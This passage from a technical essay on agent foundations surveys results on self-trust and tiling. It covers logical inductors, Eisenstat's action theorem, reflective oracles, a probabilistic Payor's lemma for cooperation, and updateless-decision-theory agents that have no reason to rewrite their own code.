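up to an error that shrinks to nothing. In the cases where its later probability is above p, with a soft edge, the inductor expects x to be true at least a fraction p of the time. This is a probabilistic replacement for □x → x, and the inductor doesn't need to know what it will later believe. But the theorem is only about beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that a logical inductor isn't a decision-making algorithm and may have poor beliefs about what would follow from something it knows to be false. Trusting a successor's beliefs isn't yet trusting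 what it will do.

### From beliefs to actions

Sam Eisenstat, who discovered the Troll Bridge problem, proved a limited result about actions. An agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, forever. Its payoff is a known, computable function of the whole sequence, and finitely many choices are enough to determine the payoff to any desired accuracy. At each step the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each choice, and it takes the one with the higher estimate. For any fixed k, the expected gain from letting some other efficient algorithm make the next k choices instead, as a share of what is still at stake, tends to zero or less.

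The proof assumes that the agent's estimate for "the choice I will make, whatever it is" approaches its estimate for the best specific choice, even if the other algorithm has made the last few choices. Some environments violate this assumption. For example, if the environment predicts the agent's choice and punishes exactly that choice, the agent may expect 0 from whatever it will choose and ½ from each choice considered separately.

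The result has other restrictions that are hard to remove:

- The other algorithm must choose without looking at the environment or at the inductor's prices. This excludes any rival as sophisticated as the agent.
- The number k can't grow. The agent's errors about each further step die out in their own time, and if new steps keep arriving, there may never be a day when all the errors are small. The agent is like a swimmer who could reach a distant island by simply continuing, but who stays on the beach for fear of giving up somewhere on the way.
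- The payoff depends only on the choices and not on anyone's prediction of them, so in Newcomb's problem the agent takes both boxes.

An agent also gets no feedback on choices it never makes. This matters particularly for rewriting its own code, which it may never have tried.

### Reflective oracles

Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed another way for agents to reason about their equals. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about whether a program's probability of returning 1 is above a given number, and the program may itself query the oracle. If a program asks about its own output and then does the opposite, the oracle answers at random, with the probabilities needed to keep its answers consistent. Two agents that use the oracle can therefore each model the other completely without an endless regress.

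No real computer could run such an oracle. *Seeking Collaborators* describes it as a kind of prophecy, in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any other, including its own. This also makes it a poor model of trust, because the original problem was how an agent can reason about its successor's choices, and an agent that can foresee everything its successor will do has no need for that reasoning.

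### Payor's lemma with probabilities

None of these constructions restores the cooperation that Löb's theorem provided. Payor's lemma looked more promising, because its proof doesn't use internal necessitation. For belief, it would read: if the system proves Bel(Bel(x) → x) → x, then it proves x. Demski's 2023 proof makes two assumptions:

1. If the system proves x, it proves that P(x) = 1.
2. If it proves x → y, it proves that P(x) ≤ P(y).

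Belief doesn't obey the full distribution rule. An agent that gives both x and x → y a probability of 0.91 may give y only 0.82, which is below the threshold. But Payor's proof uses distribution just once, on the tautology x → (Bel(x) → x), so the second assumption is enough. Löb's proof also needs distribution for conditionals that the system hasn't proved.

Demski wasn't sure that the assumptions were reasonable. Giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them, but it wasn't clear whether they remained consistent once contradictions had to have probability 0. Yudhister Kumar tried to settle this in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* by deriving the assumptions in the 2013 logic, which is known to be consistent. Kumar then applied the lemma to a group whose members each have their own threshold for belief.

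The derivation assumes that the system assigns probability 1 only to sentences it proves. Demski replied in the comments that this assumption is false. A sentence L equivalent to "P(L) < 1" must have probability 1 in that logic, yet it is neither provable nor true. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", but stood by some of its intuitions.

I think the group rule has a worse problem, even if the assumptions are consistent. Let E be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each agent cooperates if it believes "if we believe E, then E". Suppose that one member is DefectBot and that contradictions have probability 0.

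1. The system proves that E is false. By the second assumption, it proves that P(E) = 0, and so that nobody believes E.
2. "If we believe E, then E" now has a false "if" clause, so the system proves it, and the other agents believe it.
3. The other agents therefore cooperate with a program that always defects.

Line 1 fails for agents that use proofs in a single system, because the system can't prove that E has no proof. Agents that can know what they don't believe avoid the obstacle to self-trust, but they also lose this protection. They could be required to believe E as well, but then they might all give E a probability of 0 and defect, like the two programs that wait to believe in each other's cooperation.

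### An updateless agent that leaves itself alone

The tiling theorem of Demski and colleagues concerns actions directly. Their agent follows the first version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.0. After an observation o, it takes the action a with the highest value of

E(payoff | I do a when I observe o),

where the expectation comes from its prior beliefs, before it learned o. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but by the prior, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. Other agents might want to rewrite themselves before the toss so that they would pay. The UDT agent has no need to.

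In the theorem, a self-modifying action fixes what the agent will do after one other observation, and it can't trigger further modifications. Call the action it fixes b. The proof compares this with ordinary actions:

1. Modifying itself to do b later is worth the same as an ordinary action now that looks identical from outside, together with doing b later. For a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron, the ordinary action is to pretend to do so. Demski and colleagues assume this as a condition of fairness, since the world could otherwise punish agents just for leaving themselves alone.
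2. This is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later.
3. By an assumption called *Faith in Joint Argmax*, the agent expects at least as much from the best action now together with "whatever the best pair prescribes for later".
4. The agent is certain that the later action its rule selects is the one the best pair prescribes, and that it will follow its rule. These are two more assumptions.
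5. So some ordinary action is worth at least as much as the modification.

The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument relies only on how the agent will choose, so the agent doesn't have to predict its later action.

The first half of line 4 can fail. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, UDT 1.0 chooses red, and the agent would do better to rewrite itself. A later version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing all its actions together, but the agent then makes only one decision and has no second one to trust.

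Demski and colleagues consider line 3 too strong. The agent may not know which action it will take later, but it must either estimate that action's value as accurately as if it knew the action, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 logic could provide these, but no program can compute it.

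A logical inductor is computable, but it doesn't suit an updateless agent well. Updateless decision theory (UDT) judges actions by the agent's earliest beliefs, and an inductor's early beliefs, which it expresses as prices, can be almost anything. Eisenstat proposed a modification that treats each day's change in prices as an ordinary update on learning the new prices. Demski and colleagues think the modification needs more conditions, because its current ones still allow an agent to be certain that prices will never change.

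### Letting the errors average out

*Tiling Without Omniscience* calls the requirement in line 3 logical omniscience and tries to remove it. If the agent's estimate in that line falls short by an error ε, no later step makes the error larger, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. If the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns the value of each pair of actions from experience, its average error over the first T rounds tends to zero as T grows. It may still prefer self-modification by a wide margin, but in a shrinking share of the rounds.

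This version still needs conditions on how the agent's choices are related, including that what it does after one observation gives no information about what it does after the other. This is a strong condition when both choices come from the same algorithm. The paper avoids it by having the agent commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The agent can then learn what a modification is worth without rewriting itself because, under the fairness assumption, the modification is equivalent to an ordinary pair of actions. An agent that makes the decision only once can't learn in this way.

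Demski has relaxed the theorem in another way. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain, and allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* uses the prices of one logical inductor to value both the agent's present choices and its later ones. A successor that ran its own inductor would have different prices, and the paper leaves open how the first agent should value that successor's choices.
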